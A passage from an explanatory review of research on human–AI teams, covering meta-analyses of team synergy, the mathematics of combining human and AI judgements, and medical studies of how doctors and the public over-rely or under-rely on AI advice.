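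The 1,955 effect sizes gave an average augmentation of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Synergy averaged −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), but that estimate uses only the 171 effect sizes for which the AI was also measured alone. Outlier tests flagged 8 of the 54 experiments behind it, and leaving them out changed the average to −0.20. The direction of the result therefore seems more certain than its size. The intervals from the two reviews also overlap so much that the change from −0.23 to −0.35 is no evidence that teams have got worse.

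Both augmentation figures may be too high. In both reviews, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over the person alone, as would happen if small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. Neither review found clear signs of this pattern for synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues also argued in 2024 that publication bias is unlikely to explain an average loss, because journals would be more likely to favour gains from teamwork.

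### Why the predictors may not be causes

In the 2024 review, the relative ability of the person and the AI predicted both augmentation and synergy, and the type of task predicted synergy. In 2026, relative ability again predicted augmentation, which was larger when the AI was the stronger member. Experiments in which the person and the AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks, also showed more augmentation and more synergy in 2026. The 2024 review had only four effect sizes from such experiments, too few to tell whether the same was true. Explanations were associated with more augmentation in 2026 but made no difference in 2024.

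The statistical evidence linking division of labour to synergy is fairly weak. The p-value was 0.031, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if division of labour had no effect. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features against two outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. A standard correction for just two tests would require a p-value below 0.025.

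Even a strong link between dividing a task and better team performance wouldn't show that the division caused the improvement. Experimenters who want to divide a task between a person and an AI have to choose one that can be divided, and they may build an AI specifically for its part. If the team then does well, the reason could be the division, the task or the AI. A meta-analysis can't separate these factors when they occur together, because nobody assigned them to the experiments at random.

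The 2024 data offer an example. Suppose the kind of task has no effect, and synergy depends only on who is better alone, averaging 0.46 when it is the person and −0.54 when it is the AI. For any group of results, the average would then be:

synergy = 0.46 × share where the person is better − 0.54 × share where the AI is better

If people were better than the AI in 73% of the creation results and 27% of the decision results, the averages would be 0.19 and −0.27, as the review found. The actual shares may differ, but the review's supplement suggests a gap in this direction. Teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 on creation tasks and by only 0.22 on decision tasks, while their lead over people was similar on both, so the AI was weaker relative to people in the creation experiments. Teams may have looked good on creation tasks partly because the AI of 2020–2023 was bad at them. By the 2026 review,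 people and generative AI performed about equally well on such tasks.

Synergy also rose with the year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe as a potential sign of progress. But the team's lead over the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.67 over the same years, while its lead over people alone changed much less. Later experiments seem to have used AI systems that were weaker relative to the participants, which would raise synergy even if people had become no better at using them.

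### Feedback and explanations

Berger and colleagues think the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most participants had little chance to learn. In a reanalysis published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, they recorded what practice and feedback each of the 74 studies had offered. Only ten gave participants the right answer after they had decided, and nearly all of those did so after every trial. A typical participant judged 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback. By comparison, one of the two amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament had played over 10,000 engine games.

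The researchers compared the 98 effect sizes from conditions with feedback with the other 272, and then looked separately at conditions in which the AI explained its answers:

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
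| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Only the last row is clearly different from zero, but the last two rows do seem to differ from each other. Berger and colleagues put the difference at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Their Bayes factor was 21, meaning the data were 21 times as likely if feedback mattered in these conditions as if it didn't. The Bayes factor was only 2.4 for all conditions together, and feedback made no clear difference without explanations.

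Explanations may make an AI's mistakes more persuasive unless feedback reveals them. This would also account for the 2024 finding that explanations made no difference on average, since most of the studies that offered explanations gave no feedback.

The evidence on feedback is limited to ten studies covering 14 tasks, and the crucial group has only 24 effect sizes. The number of conditions with explanations is also unclear. The 2024 review counted 142 and the reanalysis 172, although Berger and colleagues say they used the original coding. Studies with feedback may also have differed from the others in ways that helped their teams. The researchers checked this by adding the 2024 review's other features to the analysis one at a time. The effects kept the same direction in all 12 versions, but the check could not cover features that nobody had recorded.

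Berger and colleagues also examined three studies that published each participant's answers in order. Participants who had useful signals to learn from followed the AI more as the session went on, provided it was the better performer, while those without such signals did not. This is more direct evidence of learning than a comparison between studies. It also suggests that averages over a whole session understate how well people do by the end. However, learning to follow a better AI brings a team up to the AI's level, and people must also learn when not to follow it if the team is to do better than the AI.

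According to idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release about the reanalysis, it is still unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI. A chatbot could adapt its explanations to each person, but people would still need to find out whether the explanations were right.

### How much the averages can tell

Results vary very widely around the averages. In the 2024 review, 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between results rather than the luck of who took part. The figure in 2026 was 93.8%. These percentages don't measure how far apart the results were, but the 2024 review also estimated the variance of the true effects at 1.19, a standard deviation of about 1.09. If the effects follow a bell curve around the average of −0.23, about 42% of them are above zero, which indicates synergy, and the middle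 95% run from roughly −2.4 to 1.9. Similarly, of 315 raw results from decision tasks that measured accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular team.

About three-quarters of the variation in synergy was between experiments, and a quarter was between results from the same experiment. Within an experiment, researchers often vary the AI's explanations or the display while keeping the task and participants the same. The split suggests that these adjustments matter less than the choice of task, people and AI. Few experiments had tried larger changes in process, so the split provides little evidence about their effects.

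The average of −0.23 reflects the mix of tasks researchers chose as much as it reflects teamwork. One of the referees wrote that studies tend to focus on tasks where AI performs well, so teams will rarely beat both the person and the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues replied by listing five papers that had found synergy. Those papers show that synergy is possible, but they don't answer the point about selection, which Vaccaro and colleagues later acknowledged as a limitation. AI alone did better than people alone in two-thirds of the 2024 results. If people had done better in 54% of the results instead of 33%, and the average for each group had stayed the same, overall synergy would have been about zero.

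Berger and colleagues classified all 370 effect sizes as coming from artificial laboratory or online settings, not from people doing their ordinary jobs, and 332 came from a single session. In 88 cases, participants had no financial incentive to do well, and for another 141 the papers lacked this information. At work, people may have months to learn an AI's weaknesses and more reason to care about the result, but they may also grow careless or be short of time. We therefore can't assume that laboratory results understate how well teams perform at work.

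The referee who raised the choice of tasks also objected that an average doesn't capture rare but serious errors. The journal's editors sent the first version of the paper back for major changes in May 2023. That version covered 25 papers and included programming experiments with GPT-3, an early language model. Vaccaro and colleagues dropped those experiments and added augmentation as a second measure. They also recommended that future studies weight errors by how serious they are, which accepted the referee's point but didn't test it. Small experiments could hardly have tested it. If an AI makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 cases, a random set of 30 cases has a 97% chance of containing none, however many people judge them. The pooled results therefore don't show whether people catch such mistakes.

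The synergy measure itself has a bias against teams. Both reviews take as the baseline whichever member had the higher measured score, and the higher of two imprecise scores is often the one that got lucky. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, analyse this "winner's curse" for experiments that compare treatments, such as two versions of a web page, but the mathematics also applies here. When two members are equally good and an experiment measures each independently with the same standard error, the higher score will on average be too high by:

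bias = standard error ÷ √π

Suppose a person and an AI would both score 70% in the long run, and each measured score has a standard error of three points, as it would with 25 people whose individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. The higher of the two measured scores will then average 71.7%. A team that also scores 70% would appear to be 1.7 points worse than its better member, a g of about −0.11, even though all three are equally good.

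The bias shrinks quickly as the gap between the members' true performance grows. It falls to about a quarter of a point when one is five points better than the other, and almost disappears at ten points. It can't explain the large losses in experiments where the AI was far ahead, but it could make some teams look like failures when the human and the AI performed about equally well. In practice, its size also depends on how the AI's score varies, which depends more on the choice of test cases than on the number of participants.

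Experimenters can reduce the bias by cross-fitting. They use half of the data to decide which member is better and the other half to measure that member's score, then swap the halves and average the results. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting removed bias best when the options were similar, while the ordinary average worked best when they were far apart.

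## When combining two judgements can help

We can't tell from the averages of many experiments whether a particular team will succeed, but we can work out what it would need with fairly simple mathematics. The main factors are how accurate each member is at the task, how much the person's errors differ from the AI's, and the rule for combining their answers. These correspond roughly to the task, the person and the process.

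### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a person and an AI each estimate a number, such as the price of a house. Neither is consistently too high or too low, but individual estimates miss by some typical amount. Let s_A be the standard deviation of the AI's errors, s_H that of the person's, and r the correlation between them. The team takes a weighted average, with weight w on the person and 1 − w on the AI. The variance of its error (the standard deviation squared) is:

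(1 − w)² × s_A² + w² × s_H² + 2w(1 − w) × r × s_A × s_H

This is smallest when:

w = (s_A² − r × s_A × s_H) ÷ (s_A² + s_H² − 2r × s_A × s_H)

The statisticians Bates and Granger published this method for pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the version for any number of forecasts.

The denominator is positive unless the two errors are identical, so the sign of w depends on the numerator. If the AI is the more accurate member, the person should get a positive weight only when r is below s_A ÷ s_H, the smaller error divided by the larger. Physicists use the same threshold when they combine measurements, as *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) explains.

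For example, let s_A = 1, s_H = 2 and r = 0.3. The person's best weight is (1 − 0.6) ÷ (1 + 4 − 1.2), or about 0.11, and it makes the team's typical error 2% smaller than the AI's. Giving both members equal weight makes it about 25% larger. Any weight above 0.21 makes the team worse than the AI alone. The results for other correlations, with the same two members, are:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the person | Error with best weight | Error with equal weights |
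|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.26 | −23% | −3% |
| 0 | 0.20 | −11% | +12% |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | −2% | +25% |
| 0.5 | 0 | no change | +32% |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | −11% | +43% |

If the person were as accurate as the AI, giving their judgements equal weight would reduce the error by 19% at a correlation of 0.3. Doubling the person's typical error removes nearly all of that gain, which supports the view that the gap in ability matters most. Process still matters, but when the gap is this wide, a bad process can increase the error far more than a good one can reduce it.

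The negative weight in the last row means that the team should move away from the person's estimate. If the AI estimates 100 and the person 106, the best combined estimate is 98. The two tend to err in the same direction and the person errs further, so a higher estimate from the person suggests that both are too high. *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable* (2014) points out that a negative weight puts the combined estimate outside the range between the two. Few teams would deliberately choose such an estimate, and *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) warns that negative weights can be unstable.

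The formula assumes that neither member has a consistent bias, that errors matter in proportion to their square, and that the team knows s_A, s_H and r. The correlation, r, is often hard to measure. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the weight of 0.11 would increase the error by nearly 2%. The formula also gives the person the same weight in every case, whereas someone who knows about a broken leg can take over only in that case.

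Averaging two estimates can be more accurate than choosing the better one. Suppose the true price is 100, the AI estimates 90 and the person 120. The better estimate misses by 10, but a weighted average that gives the person's estimate a weight of one-third is exactly 100. Always choosing the better answer is a much harder standard to beat than the one for synergy. Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a team can beat it by blending numerical estimates, but never by picking one member's answer each time.

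### Settling disagreements

Two yes-or-no answers have no midpoint, so a team that sticks to its members' answers can gain only when they disagree. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, on average:

- Both are right in 72.
- Only the AI is right in 18.
- Only the person is right in 8.
- Both are wrong in 2.

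The person and the AI disagree in 26 cases. The AI is right in 18 of these (69%), so the team beats the AI only if it settles more than 18 correctly. If the team settled them by tossing a coin, it would get 85 answers right on average, five fewer than the AI. If it settled them all correctly, it would get 98.

If the two tend to fail on the same cases, the team has fewer disagreements to gain from and must settle more of them correctly:

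| Correlation of errors | Cases where both are wrong | Cases where they disagree | Disagreements the team must settle correctly | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 26 | more than 69% | 98 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 20 | more than 75% | 95 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 14 | more than 86% | 92 |
| 0.67 | 10 | 10 | impossible | 90 |

In the last row, the person also gets all of the AI's mistakes wrong, so there is nothing for the person to correct.

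To settle more than 69% of disagreements correctly, the team needs some sign of who is right in a given case, and the person's confidence can provide one. Suppose the person is sure in half the cases and right in 95% of those, and unsure in the other half and right in 65%. The AI is right 90% of the time in both halves. When the two disagree, the person is right about 68% of the time if sure, and the AI is right about 83% of the time if the person is unsure. If the team follows the person only when the person is sure, it settles 79% of disagreements correctly and gets 92.5% of all cases right. Experiments have to establish whether real people's confidence is a good enough guide.

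### Why confidence guarantees nothing

Confidence helped in that example because the errors were independent. When they aren't, relying on confidence can backfire. Suppose a person is 70% sure of every answer and gets 70 out of 100 cases right. The AI is 80% sure in 50 cases and gets 40 of them right. It is 60% sure in the other 50 and gets 30 right. Both are calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right. The team follows whichever member is more confident.

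Now suppose the person is right in all 50 cases where the AI is 80% sure, but in only 20 of the others. The team gets 40 right by following the AI in the first group and 20 by following the person in the second. Its total is 60, ten fewer than either would get alone.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that the problem is general. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions, calibrated members and any fixed rule that turns the members' probabilities into one answer. If such a rule never does worse than the less accurate member in any situation, it must essentially always follow the same member. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident member each do worse than the less accurate member in some situations.

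The one exception is complete certainty. A calibrated member who is 100% sure is always right, so the other can safely defer. Being 95% sure is not enough, because that figure is an average over all cases and may be far too high for cases where the other member disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest a cautious process based on this exception, in which one member decides and the other overrides only obvious errors.

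The theorem rules out only a guarantee of success, so a team can still do well if its members' errors are independent, or if somebody has data on how both members performed in the same cases. The trained manager in Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess simulation had learned from such data. Real teams also differ from the theorem's assumptions. People are often badly calibrated, which makes their task harder, but they can examine the case itself and don't have to rely on two probabilities.

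In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) assume that each team member receives noisy evidence following a bell curve, and that confidence depends on the strength of that evidence. Under these assumptions, they derive a critical level of correlation between the members' errors, above which no rule based on their answers and confidence can achieve synergy. They also derive bounds on the gain, which grows with the difference in how well each member's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

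The mathematics does not support the correlation threshold as a general limit. Guo and colleagues put the threshold for two equally accurate members at roughly the members' accuracy. They derive this only for accuracies near 50%, but apply it to members who are right 75% or 80% of the time. At 80%, their full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, although no correlation can exceed 1. Their formula for the best team accuracy also gives impossible results. For two independent members who are each right about 69% of the time, it gives 93%, but a team that was right whenever either member was right would reach only 90%. In the standard version of this model, two equally accurate members always gain from pooling their evidence unless it is perfectly correlated.

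Their data are more useful. Among 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition program, the 2,153 below the estimated threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while the other 1,847 gained 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. This difference could arise without a sharp threshold, since pairs that share more errors have fewer disagreements to gain from. Pairs gained 2.1 points when the two members' confidence was about equally informative and 5.8 when the members differed most in this respect.

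### How correlated the errors are

The 4,000 pairings used images from an earlier experiment, which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) describe in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. In that experiment, 145 people sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same 4,800 pictures, but the participants never saw the networks' answers. A statistical model later combined the two sets of answers, using pictures with known answers to estimate how reliable each set was and how closely they were correlated. The experiment therefore shows what a good process could get from combining the answers, but not how people use advice.

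The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. As a result, a person paired with a network could beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, but only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. So replacing the person with a second AI would not always work as well, at least with these networks, which are now old.

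Confidence ratings also improved accuracy. On the least distorted pictures, combining people's and networks' answers alone gave 89.5% accuracy. Adding people's confidence raised this to 90.3%, and adding the networks' confidence instead raised it to 92.5%. Adding both, and correcting for the mistakes that people and networks each tended to make in particular categories, raised it to 93.3%. On the most distorted pictures, the same additions raised accuracy from 63.6% to 74.8%. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* later adapted the method to language models.

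Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may share more of people's mistakes. Byun and Wilder tested this on forecasts in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026). They first worked out when someone can safely use an AI without knowing how good it is. In their model, the person knows their own accuracy and how the AI's forecasts relate to their own. All they know about the AI's accuracy is that its forecasts have at least some minimum relationship with the truth.

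If the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's, or tend to go the other way, a cautious rule guarantees an improvement. The person takes the part of the AI's forecast that their own forecast could not have predicted and moves a small step in that direction. If the two share errors, the guarantee holds only when:

shared error < minimum relationship between AI and truth × share of the person's signal that is noise

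"Shared error" and "relationship" here are covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together. The more error the person and the AI share, the better the AI or the worse the person must be for the condition to hold. Someone who knew all these quantities exactly would not need the condition, since almost any new information would help. The condition guarantees only augmentation, not synergy.

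Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Instructing the model to reason as a contrarian lowered these figures to 0.50 and −0.34. The second was the only negative correlation among 12 combinations of prompt and task.

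That exception shows that a less accurate AI can improve human forecasts more. The contrarian prompt increased GPT-5's own squared error on the social science experiments by 23%. But combining its forecasts with human ones, after statistical adjustment, reduced the error of the human forecasts by 6.5%, compared with 2.7% under the ordinary prompt. On ForecastBench, no prompt reduced the error by even 1%.

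The ForecastBench correlation probably overstates how much the model reasons like people. If two forecasters answer 50% to every yes-or-no question, their errors match perfectly because neither can predict the outcome. The human forecasts in the data also had an average squared error of 0.514 before adjustment, about twice the error from always answering 50%. This is surprisingly high and might indicate a problem with the data.

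### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared information can also mislead people about how much they have learned. Suppose three equally reliable sales suggest that a house is worth $300,000, $360,000 and $300,000. The person knows about the first two and the AI has the last two, so each estimates $330,000. The matching estimates seem to confirm each other, but both include the $360,000 sale. Averaging the two estimates counts that sale twice and gives $330,000, while the average of all three sales is $320,000.

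Treating two judgements as independent when they rest on the same evidence can cause large errors. Economists call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83%. But if the AI has only repeated the doctor's judgement from the same evidence, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the second flag as independent will greatly overestimate it.

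The framework's thresholds for helping and replacing a person assume that the person makes this mistake. The framework measures ability by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the errors. Let P_H be the person's precision, P_A the AI's, and P_0 the precision of what anyone would know before looking at the case, such as typical local prices. Overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The average squared errors are:

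- person alone: 1 ÷ (P_0 + P_H)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (P_0 + P_A)
- team: 1 ÷ T + 2 × overlap × P_A ÷ T², where T = P_0 + P_H + P_A

The last term is the cost of overlap. If overlap is below one-half, the AI always helps the person. Above one-half, it helps only if P_A is greater than (2 × overlap − 1) × (P_0 + P_H). The AI should replace the person once its own error is below both of the others. With P_0 and P_H both equal to 1, the thresholds are:

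| Overlap | AI helps the person when its precision is | AI alone is best when its precision is |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | above 0 | above 2.6 |
| 60% | above 0.4 | above 1.2 |
| 85% | above 1.4, too late for synergy | above 1.0 |

At 60% overlap, the team is best only when the AI's precision is between 0.4 and 1.2, and at 85% overlap it is never best. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always gain from the AI's new information, so all the losses in this model come from misusing that information.

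The model assumes that errors follow a bell curve, that the pieces of evidence are independent, and that the person knows how precise both members are. It also assumes that the person never learns about the overlap. In practice, feedback could teach the person about the overlap, and an AI with a new source of data could change how much overlap there is.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model to yes-or-no decisions and add trust, the weight a person gives the AI compared with the weight it should get. Too little trust can protect people who double-count. If they give a weak AI the full weight it should get, it harms their decisions once overlap passes 50%. If they give it about a quarter of that weight, it harms them only once overlap passes about 86%. But people with low trust also make too little use of good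 advice, so the AI alone becomes the better choice sooner.

Kong and colleagues applied this model to 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI only 28.5% of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone did better than people working with it. The researchers estimate that correcting this lack of trust would add about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. The main measurable problem was that people ignored good advice. Because the overlap was fairly small, the researchers could not tell clearly from the data whether people double-counted.

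In the model, even people who completely ignore the overlap between what they know and what the AI tells them benefit from its help when that overlap is small. The opening claim of MIT's press release about this work, WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, is therefore too strong. It says that even the most capable AI won't make people more accurate if they don't realise it is telling them what they already know.

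### Answers that neither member had

Most of these results treat the two judgements as finished before anyone combines them. In a conversation, an AI's question may remind a doctor of a symptom, or a doctor's objection may lead the AI to consider another disease. The team can then reach an answer that neither member started with. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude such discussion from their limits. The other formulas do not cover it either, because discussion changes the evidence as well as how the team weighs it.

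This can happen even with a yes-or-no question. In the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues re-examined, clinicians sometimes rejected an answer that both they and the AI had given, perhaps after looking at the case again. Of the 594 times they did so, they corrected a shared mistake in 316 and abandoned a correct answer in 278.

The balance varied between studies. In one, 21 specialists judged video clips of growths in the bowel, and the team made 359 more correct decisions than the specialists had alone. Changes to shared answers accounted for a net 72, or a fifth, of these. In a study of spinal X-rays, such changes corrected 10 mistakes and introduced 16.

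## Whether people can tell when the AI is wrong

A person who has the final say improves on an AI only by overruling it in the right cases. In the earlier example, where the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, the person has to settle more than 69% of their disagreements correctly to do better than the AI alone. Much of the evidence on whether people can do this comes from medicine, where researchers can set cases with known answers and compare the AI's advice with people's decisions.

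### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Medical researchers often call over-reliance "automation bias". The same doctor can accept a wrong diagnosis for one patient and reject a right one for the next, so a team's accuracy doesn't show which mistake is more common. The rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show this either, because the diagnoses a doctor rejects may be right or wrong.

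An experiment can separate over-reliance from under-reliance by recording the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that clinics keep the same record. To measure over-reliance, researchers count how often people switched when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. To measure under-reliance, they count how often people kept their answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. If people see the AI's advice before forming a view, they have no first answer to record, but researchers can still compare how well they do with right and wrong advice.

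Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested whether GPT-5's suggestions helped 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnose difficult kidney cases. Participants without AI had the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw the suggestions. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time, so participants did better with its help than without it, but worse than GPT-5 alone.

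In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Only 1 of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so the true rate of over-reliance is probably higher than 1 in 69. Even so, these doctors made far more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Campagner and colleagues found the same imbalance in the four medical studies in which the AI was stronger than the clinicians.

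### Right answers that doctors did not use

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an older trial, first drew wide attention to this problem. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources. Graders marked the doctors' full reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for each and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

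The doctors with GPT-4 could therefore have scored much higher. But the researchers had refined the instructions for GPT-4's solo test and gave it each case in full, while the doctors decided what to ask. They may have asked poor questions, or received good answers and dismissed them. As the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, Goh and colleagues did not test these explanations. The result also did not hold for every medical task. In a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors deciding how to manage patients' care scored higher with GPT-4 than without it.

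In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 doctors on Goh's cases, using the same scoring scheme. They customised GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's and list where the two disagreed. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the doctor or the AI answered first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of doctors who used it.

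GPT-4's solo score was about the same as in Goh's trial, so a better model doesn't explain the improvement. Everett and colleagues credit the new design. But more of their doctors regularly used generative AI (27 of 70 used it at least weekly, compared with 8 of 50 in Goh's trial), so they may have been better at using it. The AI's help also made some answers worse. Among doctors who answered before seeing its analysis, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

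### Misreading a probability

The doctors in those trials had to accept or reject a suggested diagnosis. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied a program that instead gave a probability for each possible finding. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each reading, the radiologist had the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

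The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range.

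Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two errors, the first of which is giving the AI too little weight. They describe how radiologists combined the evidence with a formula that uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

final odds = (radiologist's own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Both powers would be 1 for someone who weighed everything correctly. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI provides new evidence with a strength of 9. The correct final odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, or a probability of 69%. With the measured weights, the radiologist ends up at only 34%.

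Giving good evidence too little weight still moves an estimate in the right direction, so this error can't explain why some predictions did harm. The second error can explain it. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray. Suppose the AI gives a 30% probability for a finding that only 10% of patients have. A radiologist who has already noticed the same shadow and put the probability at 50% should probably lower that estimate, even though 30% is above the 10% base rate. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

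### Answers lost in conversation

Members of the public face a further difficulty, because they have to describe their symptoms to a chatbot before it can help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 people in Britain on ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants imagined having the symptoms, named the conditions they had considered, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all widely available in 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

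The researchers measured how often a relevant condition came up at each stage:

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Chatbot, at some point in its conversation with a user | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| User's final answer | less than 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The chatbots alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time. Their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

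Missing information accounts for some of the loss between the first two stages. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. Only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The chatbots' advice also changed with small differences in wording. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

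Even more often, the chatbot gave a right answer that was missing from the user's final answer. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed 1.3 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose hardly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. It is unclear from these figures whether users misunderstood the right suggestion, disbelieved it or just left it out. The scoring also favoured longer lists, since an answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition. But when the researchers had a language model play the patient instead, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, so losing this many right answers isn't inevitable.

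Poor input can also make an AI that works from images less accurate. The thyroid review describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, and its advice did not improve the operators' decisions about whether to take a biopsy. Someone who tests an AI only on well-prepared images or complete case descriptions will therefore overestimate how often its advice is right in practice.

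### Following an AI as it fails

In all these studies the AI was fairly good, and people lost most by using it too little or misreading it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when the AI breaks down. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had scripted its suggestions to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

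Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and every suggestion in the last block was wrong, so participants rejected 58% of the suggestions and were not following the AI blindly. But half of the participants also classified each recording before seeing the suggestion, and these unaided answers remained about as accurate as at the start. From the second block on, people did worse with the AI than without it, and judging first did not prevent this. In the first block they relied on the AI too little, since accepting every suggestion would have scored 90%.

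Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether it had changed. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer became less confident in their own answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to blame themselves for the disagreements. Participants apparently never learned the right answers, so they had little other evidence of who was wrong. The test took place in a laboratory, and the AI broke down unusually quickly and completely, so a subtler fault in a busy clinic could be harder to notice.

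People don't always notice that an AI is wrong, even when they have evidence against it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to it. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well for both groups, and in another it didn't work at all. In both experiments the physicians trusted the labels, despite having information that could have shown them the labels were wrong. In the second, they also didn't realise that the treatment was useless, possibly because this requires comparing treated and untreated patients. Someone who sees treated patients recover may credit the treatment, even if those patients would have recovered anyway.

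### What expertise, confidence and experience change

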